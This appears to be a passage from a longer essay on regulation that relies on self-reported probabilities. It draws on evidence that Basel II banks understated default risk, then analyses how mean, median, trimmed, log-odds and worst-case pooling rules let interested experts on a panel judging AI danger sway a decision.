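A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum, and a lower minimum lets a bank lend more with the same capital. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, an unsecured loan of €100 to a company required €8 of capital, however risky the company was. Basel II let a bank replace this flat charge with one based on its own estimate of the probability that the borrower would default within a year, once a supervisor had approved the statistical model behind it. The rule thus directly uses a probability stated by an interested party, which no AI law yet does. The estimate isn't a prior, though, because the bank has already studied the borrower's accounts.

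Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, set out the formula. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital required per euro lent is

K = LGD · [ N( (N⁻¹(PD) + √R · N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ].

PD is the stated probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and N is the cumulative normal distribution. The N(…) term gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse.

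The capital requirement rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens. In the German data from *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), the quarter of loans with the lowest stated probabilities averaged 0.06%, for which the formula requires €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending. About 0.53% of these borrowers defaulted each year, and at that probability the formula requires €6.10.

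As with the spending on flood barriers, even slight shading benefits a bank, so shading should lower reports generally rather than produce a cluster below one number.

### The same borrower, with and without a stake

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 large ones adopted the new approach. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time because supervisors had to approve each model first. They also reported default probabilities for the portfolios they had not yet moved, where those probabilities did not affect the capital charge.

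Behn and colleagues looked for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate was used to set its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the probability of the same event, since loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all. The estimates used for capital were 22% to 29% lower, so if the other bank reported 0.50%, the estimate used for capital would typically be between 0.36% and 0.39%. The gap remained after the economists allowed for differences between banks in each year.

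Supervisors used the estimates from models awaiting approval to judge those models, so banks had a reason to make the estimates accurate, which helps the comparison. The order of approval might be a greater worry, but supervisors approved the better models first. The models already in use were slightly better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. They ranked borrowers well, but their estimates of the probability of default were too low.

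Default rates show a similar pattern. Among loans whose estimates affected capital requirements, the average stated probability of default between 2008 and 2012 was 1.8%, but 2.6% of borrowers defaulted. Among the other loans, the average was 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, the capital required for the unsecured part of the first group would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Some of that sum may reflect honest error, since it compares forecasts with outcomes in a period that began with a recession. But over the same period, the same banks' estimates for the other loans were about right or slightly pessimistic.

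The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they reported. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans whose estimates counted and 7.9% on the rest, and they charged more even when the borrower and year were the same. A bank that sincerely thought a borrower safer would normally charge it less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of probabilities, because the economists had to infer the rates from loan balances and companies' accounts, and could do so for only about 4% of their observations. Different people may also set the prices and run the default models, so a bank could charge for a risk that its modellers sincerely underestimated.

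The bias appeared in new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks' stated default probabilities understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it, and in 2010 by about 1 point more. There was no such difference among loans outside the new approach. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the stated probabilities for existing borrowers did not change significantly. A supervisor could easily have noticed a sudden drop in those, but a new loan had no earlier estimate to compare against.

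Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and the estimates could have been too low without anyone entering a false number. A loan officer with doubts about a company's management could leave them out of the model's inputs. Low estimates could also result from a winner's curse. If several banks make honest but imperfect estimates, the most optimistic bank may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimates that reach the supervisor are too low on average. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out, although the higher interest rates are evidence that it is not the whole explanation.

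### Banks that were short of capital

A bank close to its minimum capital requirement gains more from reporting a low default probability than a bank with capital to spare. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used this difference to test for shading in the United States, where several banks often share one large loan. Between 2010 and 2013, 15 banks reported default probabilities on such loans to the authorities. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's figure was from the median reported for that loan.

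Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities, by an average of 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, the reported probabilities of banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the measured risk of a typical portfolio by about a third.

Several innocent explanations don't fit this pattern. Incompetent modelling would make a bank's estimates erratic, but not consistently low. Low estimates raise a bank's measured capital ratio, so the arithmetic alone would make banks with low estimates look well capitalised rather than short of capital. The pattern also held within the same bank over time, so it can't be explained by banks with little capital being permanently more relaxed about risk. Those banks might also join only the loans they feel optimistic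 about, so Plosser and Santos looked at newly made loans that the reporting bank had organised and had other reasons to join. They found an even stronger relationship.

The bias was larger for big loans, which affect capital more, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. When banks had little capital, their stated probabilities also explained less of the interest they charged, as if they had priced loans using information they left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (2018), keeps these conclusions and warns of "the perils of regulation premised on self-reporting".

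The median estimate is a convenient benchmark, but it may be inaccurate. If 12 of the 15 banks had understated a risk, the three honest ones would have appeared to overstate it. The German study avoids this problem because it also has data on actual defaults.

### Honest error or strategic choice

Firestone and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a more reassuring result on default probabilities. They examined 659 shared loans for which at least two of nine large American banks had given estimates in May 2011. The banks often disagreed, and in more than a tenth of the pairs compared, the two estimates were over a percentage point apart. But relative to the median bank, only three of the other eight were consistently high or low by a statistically significant amount.

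This conflicts with Plosser and Santos less than it may seem to. Firestone and Rezende used a single survey to test whether each bank had its own bias, not whether that bias grew as capital ran short. None of the nine banks had yet received permission to use its estimates for capital, so the reward for shading was still in the future. And default probabilities vary so widely between loans that a modest bias is hard to detect in a sample of 659 loans.

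They found much larger consistent differences in how much banks expected to lose after a default. Seven of the eight banks differed significantly from the one in the middle, and the most pessimistic would have needed about twice as much capital as the most optimistic for the same loans. These differences could be legitimate, because some banks recover more money from failed borrowers. Banks also held smaller shares of the loans on which they expected larger losses, so they seem to have acted on their estimates, but this pattern could also arise if banks shaded their estimates most on the loans they held most of. More recent supervisory data also suggest sincere disagreement. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues find that lenders' default probabilities for the same loan are further apart when their credit models differ more.

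Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, proposes a way to distinguish strategic optimism from honest mistakes. In his model, a bank knows which of many risk models is correct and chooses which one to show the regulator. If the choice is strategic, it should become more optimistic when the bank has less capital, when demand for its loans rises, when supervision is lax, or when the capital rule responds more strongly to reported risk, whereas an honest mistake should not depend on how much the bank would gain from it. A regulator can look for these changes without knowing the true risk of any loan.

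The evidence does not fit the theory perfectly. In Germany the understatement was greatest for the safest borrowers, where a small reduction in the stated probability saves the most capital, but in the American data it was greatest for risky ones. Colliard suggests that supervisors in one country may look for odd probabilities and those in the other for odd capital charges. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test if it can explain either result in this way.

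If the regulator sets a minimum capital charge, his model also predicts that banks' reports will bunch at the highest risk that gets the minimum, like developers' reports just below a danger threshold. Suppose a bank gets the minimum charge by reporting a risk of 2% or less. A bank whose true risk is above 2%, but which would have reported 1.5% if there were no minimum, then reports exactly 2%, because a lower report would save no more capital.

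### A side bet that reveals misreporting

All of these tests need many reports. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows how to check a single person's report by asking one further question. The organiser first rewards the person for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which a better forecast gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. The organiser then offers a choice between two coin tosses, each of which combines the prize with an action that would make the event more likely.

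In one of his examples, a Democrat states the probability that her party's candidate will win an election, and the action is a donation to the campaign. One coin toss brings either both the prize and the donation or neither, and the other brings exactly one of them. If she prefers the first toss, her report was higher than her belief. If she prefers the second, it was lower, and if she has no preference, it was honest.

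This works because people misreport when the prize is worth more to them in one outcome than in the other. Let μ be her belief, and let the prize be worth v₁ to her if her candidate wins and v₀ if he loses. The scoring rule then leads her to report the probability p for which

p/(1 − p) = (v₁/v₀) · μ/(1 − μ).

She overstates the probability exactly when v₁ is larger than v₀. The donation raises her belief from μ to μ′. Her expected gain from choosing "both or neither" instead of the other toss is ½(μ′ − μ)(v₁ − v₀), which is positive exactly when v₁ is larger than v₀. Her wish to see the candidate win doesn't affect this gain, because the donation happens half the time with either toss.

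For AI, the organiser could use an action that makes danger less likely, such as paying for extra safety work, and interpret the answers the opposite way. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 2% chance that a system is dangerous, and a prize would be worth half as much to him if the system were dangerous. He would report about 1%, and the organiser could tell from his choice of coin toss that this was too low.

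But the proof assumes that the report affects only the prize. Suppose a developer values the prize the same either way, and so has no preference between the tosses, but its report also determines whether it may release a product. The developer might believe the probability is 2% but report 0.9%, and the side bet would wrongly clear it. The method therefore suits surveys whose answers don't affect any decision. A regulator could use it to check whether people in a comparison group, who have no reason to influence the decision, are reporting what they believe.

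### Running the tests on AI developers

Developers' current filings would not support any of these tests, because they seldom contain numerical probabilities. A regulator that began collecting them would need different data for each test and would have to rule out a different innocent explanation each time.

| Test | Data needed | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same system, with and without a stake | estimates from comparable people with the same evidence, only some of which count | the two groups differed from the start |
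| Reports against prices | insurance or liability contracts covering the same harm | the insurer's margin; fear of ruin |
| Bias against size of stake | repeated estimates of one system, with dates of launches and share sales | new evidence arrived at the same time |
| Bunching | dozens of numerical reports under a known threshold | people round their estimates |
| Side bet | a survey that decides nothing, about an event that someone can later check | respondents care about the action itself |

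The comparison with and without a stake is the most promising, because a regulator could create it by lottery. The regulator would give laboratory staff the same file of test results and ask each for a probability that the system is dangerous. It would tell a random half that their answers will count towards the decision and the other half that theirs are for research only. Everyone would have the same employer and similar shares in it, so a difference between the halves would be a sign of shading rather than motivated belief or self-selection. Staff in the research half would have to trust that their answers will never be used in the decision.

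The number of people required depends on how much they shade their reports. Estimates of AI risk vary so widely that one standard deviation might be a factor of ten. The regulator would need roughly 1,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction, about the size found in Germany. It would need only 16 in each half to have the same chance of detecting a tenfold reduction. Few laboratories have 1,000 people qualified to judge, so the experiment could detect large reductions but not a slight one, such as from 1.2% to 0.9%.

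Insurance prices are harder to use as evidence. A developer might state a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a year, an expected loss of $1 million, and then pay $15 million to insure against it. The gap would be worth asking about, although a cautious company may pay far more than its expected loss. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer, the premium would be weak evidence of what either believes.

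Comparing bias with the size of the stake worked for 15 banks because they reported on thousands of loans. A few AI developers with a few models each would give the regulator almost nothing to average over. A launch raises the stake, but it also usually follows new test results, so a change in the reported probability could reflect those results instead of bias. Detecting bunching, where reports cluster just below a threshold, also requires many reports. A regulator could avoid confusing bunching with rounding by setting the threshold at a number that isn't round, such as 1.3%, since honest people have no special reason to report 1.2%.

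Inspecting a developer's internal estimates to compare them with what it filed can backfire. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) explain how this happens with banks in *Regulating a Model*. In their example, a bank can build a crude model that identifies only the worst of four possible situations, or a precise one that distinguishes all four. If the regulator sees everything, the bank builds only the crude model, because the precise one would give the regulator grounds to forbid investments that benefit the bank's owners at its lenders' expense. If the bank may keep a second model private, it builds both and avoids one of the bad investments on its own. With less debt, the bank wants the precise model enough to build it even under full inspection. A developer that expects an inspection might likewise stop asking its staff for probabilities, unless it needs them for its own decisions.

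### Back-testing and floors

Back-testing means comparing stated probabilities with what later happened. German banks already had to do this every year and correct any model that was inconsistent with actual defaults, yet their estimates were too low in every year of the study. Supervisors examined one model at a time, which may be why they missed the problem. In a portfolio of 200 very safe borrowers, a stated probability of 0.06% implies 0.12 defaults a year and the actual rate of 0.53% implies about one, but a single default would not prove much. Among 10,000 such borrowers, the same rates imply 6 and 53 defaults, a difference that is much easier to detect.

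For trading risk, where results arrive daily, regulators have attached a penalty to back-testing since 1996. A bank needs more capital if its losses exceed its own forecasts too often. Colliard cites studies showing that banks' forecasts of trading risk before the financial crisis were too cautious, and the penalty may be the reason. This is the best sign that back-testing can change reports, though Behn and colleagues cite later work that found banks understating trading risk. In Colliard's model, a large enough penalty makes banks report honestly, except when the loss that would expose a bank also bankrupts it, leaving the regulator nothing to take as a penalty.

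Back-testing is nearly useless for rare AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer releases 20 systems, believes that each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and reports 0.1%. If its belief is correct and the risks are independent, there is a 67% chance that none of the systems causes a catastrophe. After 20 safe releases, the regulator would have almost no grounds for doubting the report.

The final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, relies more on limits. An input floor sets the lowest default probability a bank may use. An output floor stops a bank's own models from reducing its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard charge is €8 per €100, the floor is €5.80. A bank with only the safest quarter of the German loans would have had to hold €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied, instead of €1.90. An honest bank with equally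 low estimates would face the same increase.

Colliard warns that a floor can make other banks' reports less accurate. The floor forces the safest banks to lend less, which raises interest rates. Riskier banks still above the floor then have more to gain from lending, and can free up capital for it by choosing more optimistic models.

By September 2025, the output floor was in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions of the Basel Committee, the international body that sets these standards (Basel Committee, 2025). The United Kingdom has postponed its version to January 2027 (JD Supra). In the United States, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to complete its rules at the start of December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). The American proposal does not apply the output floor to trading risks for which banks may still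 use their own models (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*).

According to a monitoring report published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the floor raises minimum required capital by 3.6% for a group of mostly smaller banks. This increase follows from how the floor is calculated, and doesn't show that any bank reports more honestly. The Basel Committee has not yet assessed whether banks now measure risk consistently, because it is waiting for the reforms to be fully in place.

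But the floor has created another chance to test for shading. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports the Committee's projection that the floor will determine the capital requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028. Once it does, those banks can no longer reduce their required capital by slightly lowering a default probability. If they had been shading their estimates, those estimates should rise relative to other banks' estimates for the same companies.

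## Choosing how to pool the reports: averages, medians and log-odds

A regulator deciding about a single AI system will usually have too few reports to test for shading, but its choice of pooling rule determines how much a shaded report can change the result. The panel of five illustrates this. A and B want the system allowed and believe the probability of danger is 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. C has no stake and believes it is 0.8%. D and E want the system restricted and believe it is 2% and 5%. The danger threshold is still 1%.

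The mean is the sum of the reports divided by five, and the median is the middle report. The log-odds average converts each report p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), takes the mean, and converts the result back into a probability. On the log-odds scale, a fall from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as a rise from 1% to 9%.

Even if everyone reports honestly, the choice of pooling rule changes the decision. The mean is 1.68%, so the regulator restricts the system if it uses the mean. The median is 0.8% and the log-odds average is 0.84%, so it allows the system if it uses either of those. If the regulator gives each member a one-in-five chance of having the right figure, its own probability of danger is the mean. If it thinks the truth probably lies near the middle of the panel and E is mistaken, it has reason to prefer the median or the log-odds average.

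One advantage of averaging log-odds is that the regulator gets the same answer whether it pools the reports before or after updating on new evidence. This is because Bayes' rule adds the same amount, ln L, to every member's log-odds, where L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The median of an odd-sized panel has this property too, because updating doesn't change the members' ranking. The order matters with the mean, where a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 gives 23.5% if the regulator pools first and 19.7% if it updates first. A regulator using the mean should choose the order in advance, or interested parties will argue for whichever suits them.

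### When one member shades

| Reports | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1.68% (restrict) | 0.8% (allow) | 0.84% (allow) |
| A lowers 0.1% to one in a million | 1.66% (restrict) | 0.8% (allow) | 0.21% (allow) |
| E raises 5% to 50% | 10.7% (restrict) | 0.8% (allow) | 1.5% (restrict) |

A can barely lower the mean. Lowering one of five reports reduces the mean by at most a fifth of that report, which in A's case is 0.02 percentage points. Raising the same report could add nearly 20 points. When the threshold is low, honest reports are already close to zero, so a single report can raise the mean far more than it can lower it.

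E doesn't need to exaggerate. An honest 5% adds one point to the mean, so the regulator would restrict the system even if the other four all reported zero. In a panel of 50, one report of 50% would have the same effect, and a single report of 100% falls short of a 1% threshold only if the panel has more than 100 members. The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives voting power to "cranks in proportion to their crankiness", which Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) quote in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*. When the threshold is low, only cranks with high estimates gain much voting power this way.

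Exaggeration can also make later evidence irrelevant. By reporting 50%, E raises the mean to 10.7%, high enough that the regulator restricts the system even if it passes the imaginary test from the running example.

Under the log-odds average, when one member multiplies their odds by some factor, the pooled odds are multiplied by the fifth root of that factor. A's move to one in a million divides A's odds by about 1,000 and the pooled odds by about 4. E's move to 50% multiplies E's odds by 19 and the pooled odds by 1.8. E could have brought the pooled estimate to the threshold by reporting just over 11%.

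If E reports 50%, A could respond with 0.012%, which would get the system allowed again, E could respond to that with 60%, and the contest could continue indefinitely. If one of the five reports exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever the other four report, and no evidence could then lead to restriction. The exception is when another reports 100%, which leaves the formula without an answer. Less extreme reports can also make the test irrelevant. If A and B each reported less than about one in 400,000 and the others were honest, the regulator would allow the system even after a flag. Such understatement may be hard to spot, because "one in a million" is an unremarkable thing for an engineer to say.

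### When both camps go to the extremes

Suppose A and B report zero and D and E report 100%. The mean is then 40% plus a fifth of C's report, so the regulator restricts the system whatever C reports. The median is C's report, so under that rule C decides whether the regulator restricts it.

The log-odds average can't combine zero with 100%, so the regulator would have to set limits on the reports. If the limits were one in a million and 999,999 in a million, the two camps would cancel out, and C's honest 0.8% would give a pooled probability of 28%. Even if C reported one in a million, it would still be 5.9%. Symmetrical limits favour restriction because the midpoint of the log-odds scale is 50%, far above the threshold.

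Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study how much people would exaggerate if their reports were averaged. They assume that each member has an ideal result and is worse off the further the actual result is from it. A member who finds the mean too low raises their report until the mean reaches their ideal or the report reaches 100%. A member who finds it too high lowers their report until the mean reaches their ideal or the report reaches zero. In equilibrium, members report 100% if their ideal is above the result and zero if it is below. Only a member whose ideal equals the result may report something in between.

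This can happen without anyone having a stake in the system. Suppose all five members only want the pooled probability to match their own belief. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows that the result is then the median of nine numbers: the five beliefs and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. For this panel, the median is 5%, so a regulator that thought it was averaging five opinions would be using only the opinion of E, the most worried member. E reports 25%, and the other four report zero because they can't go any lower.

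In a very large group, the strategic result is the value y for which a share y of the members want a result above y. If 13% of the members want more than 13%, those members alone contribute at least 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.69%, to the honest mean. Renault and Trannoy use this reasoning to show that the strategic result can't exceed the square root of the honest mean, and a similar argument gives a lower limit. An honest mean of 1.68% could therefore lead to a strategic result anywhere from 0.84% to 13%. The distortion can be much larger upwards than downwards, because members who want a low result have little room to exaggerate.

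Some real behaviour fits the theory. French companies must pay a training tax but can choose how to divide it among schools and colleges, so the overall allocation is a weighted average of their choices. Renault and Trannoy note that companies, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. But they also cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people misrepresented their preferences only mildly, and the result fell between the honest outcome and the strategic one. Members of a real panel might also hold back because they would have to defend a report of 100% in public.

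### Why exaggeration doesn't move the median

Suppose the median is 0.8% and a member wants it lower. If that member's report is already below 0.8%, lowering it further changes nothing. The member can move the median only by reporting a figure above 0.8%, which would raise it. The same reasoning applies to a member who wants a higher median, so neither gains by exaggerating.

The general result comes from Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). Preferences are single-peaked when a person has one ideal result and likes other results less the further they lie from it on either side. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by reporting a false ideal. Moulin showed that when n people have such preferences and report only their ideals, every strategyproof rule that treats them equally and respects unanimous agreement pools the n reports with n − 1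 fixed numbers, now called phantom voters, and takes the median.

The panel of five has four phantoms. Placing two at zero and two at 100% gives the ordinary median. Placing all four at zero gives the lowest report, and placing all four at 100% gives the highest, which is a kind of worst-case rule. If the panel uses the mean instead, the same formula with phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% describes the equilibrium result of strategic exaggeration, which the mean does not prevent.

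With a single danger threshold, each of Moulin's rules amounts to a vote. The median of nine numbers is at least 1% exactly when five or more of them are, so if k phantoms are at or above 1%, the regulator restricts the system when at least 5 − k members report 1% or more. The ordinary median requires three such members. A regulator that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm could require only two, and would then restrict the system on the honest panel. No exaggerator could force a restriction alone under that rule, although D and E could do so together.

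The mean and the log-odds average are not among Moulin's rules. Every report moves them a little, so any member unhappy with the result can move it closer to what they want by exaggerating.

*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends Moulin's result to experts who give probabilities for a whole scale of outcomes, such as the strength of a volcanic eruption. It addresses cases in which experts cannot be paid for accuracy because the event is far off or a bad decision could be catastrophic. For AI, a regulator might ask experts for the probability of more than 50 deaths, more than 5,000 and so on. If it took the median separately at each level, no expert could move any of the medians towards the figure they want by misreporting. This protection holds even if the regulator has not yet decided which level matters.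 A weighted average does not provide it unless one expert has all the weight.

These guarantees concern the result a member wants, which may differ from what the member believes. A believes 0.1% and wants the system allowed, so an honest report serves A's interest well enough. But suppose C secretly owned shares in the developer and believed the probability was 1.5%. If C reported that honestly, the median would be 1.5% and the regulator would restrict the system. If C reported 0.9%, the regulator would allow it. The median removes the reason to exaggerate beyond the result a member wants, but it does not stop members from misreporting their beliefs to get that result. Wüthrich and colleagues prove, in their model of advisers with stakes, that no combination of decision rule and payments can always produce the decision that honest beliefs would have produced, unless the decision ignores those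 beliefs.

### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. When everyone reports honestly, it is 1.1%, so the regulator restricts the system. Neither A nor E can change this by reporting more extreme numbers, but B can by reporting zero. The rule then drops B's report and keeps A's 0.1%, which lowers the trimmed mean to 0.97%, and the regulator allows the system. If both camps report the extremes, the trimmed mean is at least 33% whatever C reports.

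Louis and colleagues show that strategic members should still report extremes unless the rule drops everything except the median. If each of the five members only wants the result to match their own belief, trimming one report at each end would produce 2%, the second-highest belief. The researchers also tested 135 students in groups of five, paying each more the closer the group's result came to that student's assigned ideal. Under both the mean and the trimmed mean, most reports were at one end of the scale or the other. The results differed from what honest reports would have given by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale under the trimmed mean, 8.5 under the mean and only 2.3 under the median. The students could see one another's reports change in real time, which probably made it easier to exaggerate effectively than sealed reports would.

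Field evidence is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from freestyle skiing, which switched from averaging five judges' scores to using six or seven judges and dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Before the change, judges gave their compatriots 0.37 points more, out of 100, than other judges gave them for the same run. Afterwards the gap was 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the fall was not statistically significant across the whole sample, and organisers introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores at about the same time. The published results also mark which scores were dropped, so judges may avoid extreme scores to protect their reputation for fairness. A panel on AI danger could also publish its reports and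 mark the ones it dropped.

Banks had more money at stake when they reported their borrowing costs for Libor, formerly a leading benchmark interest rate, calculated as a trimmed mean of those reports. Authorities investigated several banks for trying to manipulate it. *Are interest rate fixings fixed?* examines manipulation attempts by up to three banks at once and finds that a larger panel and the median would substantially reduce individual banks' influence on the rate.

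### What the median leaves out

The median limits the effect of a false report of 50% because it doesn't depend on how far a report is from the middle, but this limits the effect of an honest 50% too. Suppose D and E learn of a serious incident and honestly raise their probabilities to 60%, while the other three haven't seen the evidence or don't trust it. The mean rises to 24%, but the median is still 0.8%, so the regulator allows the system. If the regulator thinks there is even a 10% chance that D and E are right, its own probability of danger is at least 6%. With a cost of 1 for restricting a safe system and 99 for allowing a dangerous one, the expected cost is at least 5.9 if the regulator allows the system and at most 0.94 if it restricts it.

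Renault and Trannoy describe the choice between the mean and the median as a choice between two ways of balancing disagreement. The mean stays the same when one member's ideal rises by a point and another's falls by a point, while the median stays the same when one member at zero and another at 100% join the group. No rule that respects unanimous agreement can have both properties, though each sounds fair.

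The mean can also do better if the regulator restricts what members may report. *Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) analyses strategic members who each have private information that matters to the others. When that information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the best set of permitted reports, averaging produces better decisions overall than the median, however many members there are. With a cap of 2% on the panel of five, the opposing camps would report zero and 2%. Those four reports would average exactly 1%, so C's report would decide the outcome, as under the median. Rosar's result does not favour the mean without such a restriction. It also concerns decisions that can vary continuously, such as how much to spend, and may not carry over to a choice between restricting a system and allowing it.

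### Choosing the members

When every member has a stake, the median depends on which camp has more members. Suppose C leaves the panel. If the replacement shares A's belief of 0.1%, the median becomes 0.5% and the regulator allows the system. If the replacement shares E's belief of 5%, the median becomes 2% and the regulator restricts it. With the mean, the regulator restricts the system in either case, because E's report alone is enough to bring that about. A party that can't gain by exaggerating under the median may therefore gain a great deal by influencing an appointment.

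Adding members to the panel can also change the result. Two more members who believe 5% would raise the median to 2%. Adding only one would leave two middle reports, 0.8% and 2%, and the regulator would allow the system if its rule took the lower one and restrict it if the rule took the upper one or their midpoint. The regulator should choose this rule before anyone joins or drops out. Computer scientists study a closely related problem, in which one person casts extra ballots under false names. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) treats resistance to false names as a separate requirement from strategyproofness. An ally on the panel serves the same purpose as a false name, but the ally is a real person and may be sincere.

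Medical regulation already has disputes of this kind. Laraki and Varloot report that the US Food and Drug Administration follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70% of the time, and that conflicts of interest on those committees have caused several controversies. A neutral member in the middle, as on the panel of five, is also an obvious person to lobby. Persuading C to move from 0.8% to 1% would reverse the decision, but a much larger move by A, from 0.1% to 0.9%, would leave the median below the threshold.

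Honest estimates of AI danger differ so widely that anyone trying to influence appointments to the panel would have plenty of sincere candidates to choose from. A developer could recommend an engineer who puts the danger at 0.1%, and an advocate could recommend one who puts it at 5%. Both engineers would report their real estimates, so a penalty for false reports would not deter the developer or the advocate. Only someone independent of both could prevent them from filling the panel with their own choices.

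## What worst-case and set-based rules do to the incentive to exaggerate

A regulator that distrusts both the mean and the median can treat the reports as a credal set, from A's 0.1% to E's 5%, instead of pooling them. This is attractive when honest experts disagree 50-fold and nobody can show who is right. But under the usual decision rules for such sets, only the two ends affect the choice of action, so C, the only member without a stake, has no influence.

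### Following the highest report or the lowest

The simplest cautious rule is to restrict the system whenever the highest report is at least 1%. E's 5% is enough to trigger the restriction, and D's 2% would be enough if E left. Even if A and B both reported zero, the system would still be restricted. A single advocate can therefore force a restriction that the developers can't prevent by reporting low numbers.

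An advocate with that much control may have no need to exaggerate. E gets the restriction by honestly reporting 5% and gains nothing by reporting 50%. Someone who believes 0.5% but wants the system restricted anyway does have an incentive to exaggerate, and only has to report 1%. Under the mean, the same person in E's place would have to report 1.6%.

If a test is still to come, an advocate who expects a reassuring result again has a reason to report the highest number that others will tolerate. After a pass on the imaginary test, E's honest 5% falls to about 0.6% and the regulator allows the system. If E reports 9% instead, the figure after a pass is just over 1% and the system stays restricted. If E reports 50%, the evidence would have to favour safety by more than 99 to 1 for the system to be allowed, and at 100% no evidence would be enough.

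The opposite rule restricts the system only if every report is at least 1%, which gives any one developer a veto. A's honest report of 0.1% is enough to allow the system before the test. A flag, with its likelihood ratio of 18, would raise that figure to 1.8% and lead to a restriction. If A instead halved the report to 0.05%, a flag would raise it only to 0.9%, so the test could not lead to a restriction.

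### Counting the cost of restriction

Economists usually use "worst-case choice" in a different sense, set out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989), in which the decision-maker judges each action by the prior in the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. For allowing the system, that prior is the one with the highest probability of danger. For restricting it, that prior is the one with the lowest, because the regulator is then most likely to be holding back a safe system.

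With costs of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, the regulator restricts when

99 · p_high ≥ 1 − p_low,

where p_high and p_low are the highest and lowest reports. For other costs, the condition in terms of the danger threshold t is

(1 − t) · p_high + t · p_low ≥ t.

The lowest report's weight equals the threshold, which here is only 1%. If A reports zero instead of 0.1%, the highest report must reach 1.010% rather than 1.009% to trigger a restriction. With these costs, the theory gives an advocate practically the same control as the simple rule does.

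The two rules differ more when the costs are closer together. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, so the threshold is 50%, and the reports run from 45% to 60%. The worst expected cost is 0.60 for allowing the system and 0.55 for restricting it, so the regulator restricts. If the developer lowers its report from 45% to 2%, the worst expected cost of restricting rises to 0.98 and the regulator allows the system. Under the simple rule, the regulator would restrict in both cases because of the 60% report.

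A developer can also exaggerate the cost of restriction. If the regulator treats costs as uncertain too, the developer might persuade it that holding back a safe system could cost 50 units, perhaps because a rival country would take the lead. With the honest panel, the worst expected cost would then be about 50 for restricting and only 4.95 for allowing. E would have to report more than 50% to get the system restricted. A regulator that guards against the worst case on every question can therefore be left comparing the most alarming claims from each side.

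### Weighting the two extremes

A less pessimistic regulator might give some weight to the best case. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) traces this idea to work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. Applied directly to the reports, it means choosing a weight w and restricting the system when

w · p_high + (1 − w) · p_low ≥ t.

With a weight of 20% on the highest report, the honest panel's result is 1.08% and the regulator restricts the system. With a weight of 10%, the result is 0.59% and the regulator allows it.

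A low weight offers little protection against a large exaggeration. If E reports 100%, the result is about 1.1% even when E's report has a weight of only 1%. A can do little to offset this, because lowering A's report from 0.1% to zero reduces the result by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Enlarging the panel doesn't help either. If a Hurwicz rule gives the highest report a weight of 20%, raising that report by a point adds 0.2 points to the result, whether the panel has five members or 500. In a mean of 50 reports, raising one of them by a point adds only 0.02 points. Wüthrich and colleagues prove a benefit of this dilution when advisers have stakes in a spending decision and spending is proportional to the mean report. For a given budget and given total stakes, the smallest distortion that any payment scheme can guarantee is roughly inversely proportional to the number of advisers. A regulator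 that fixes the weight of the highest report gives up this benefit.

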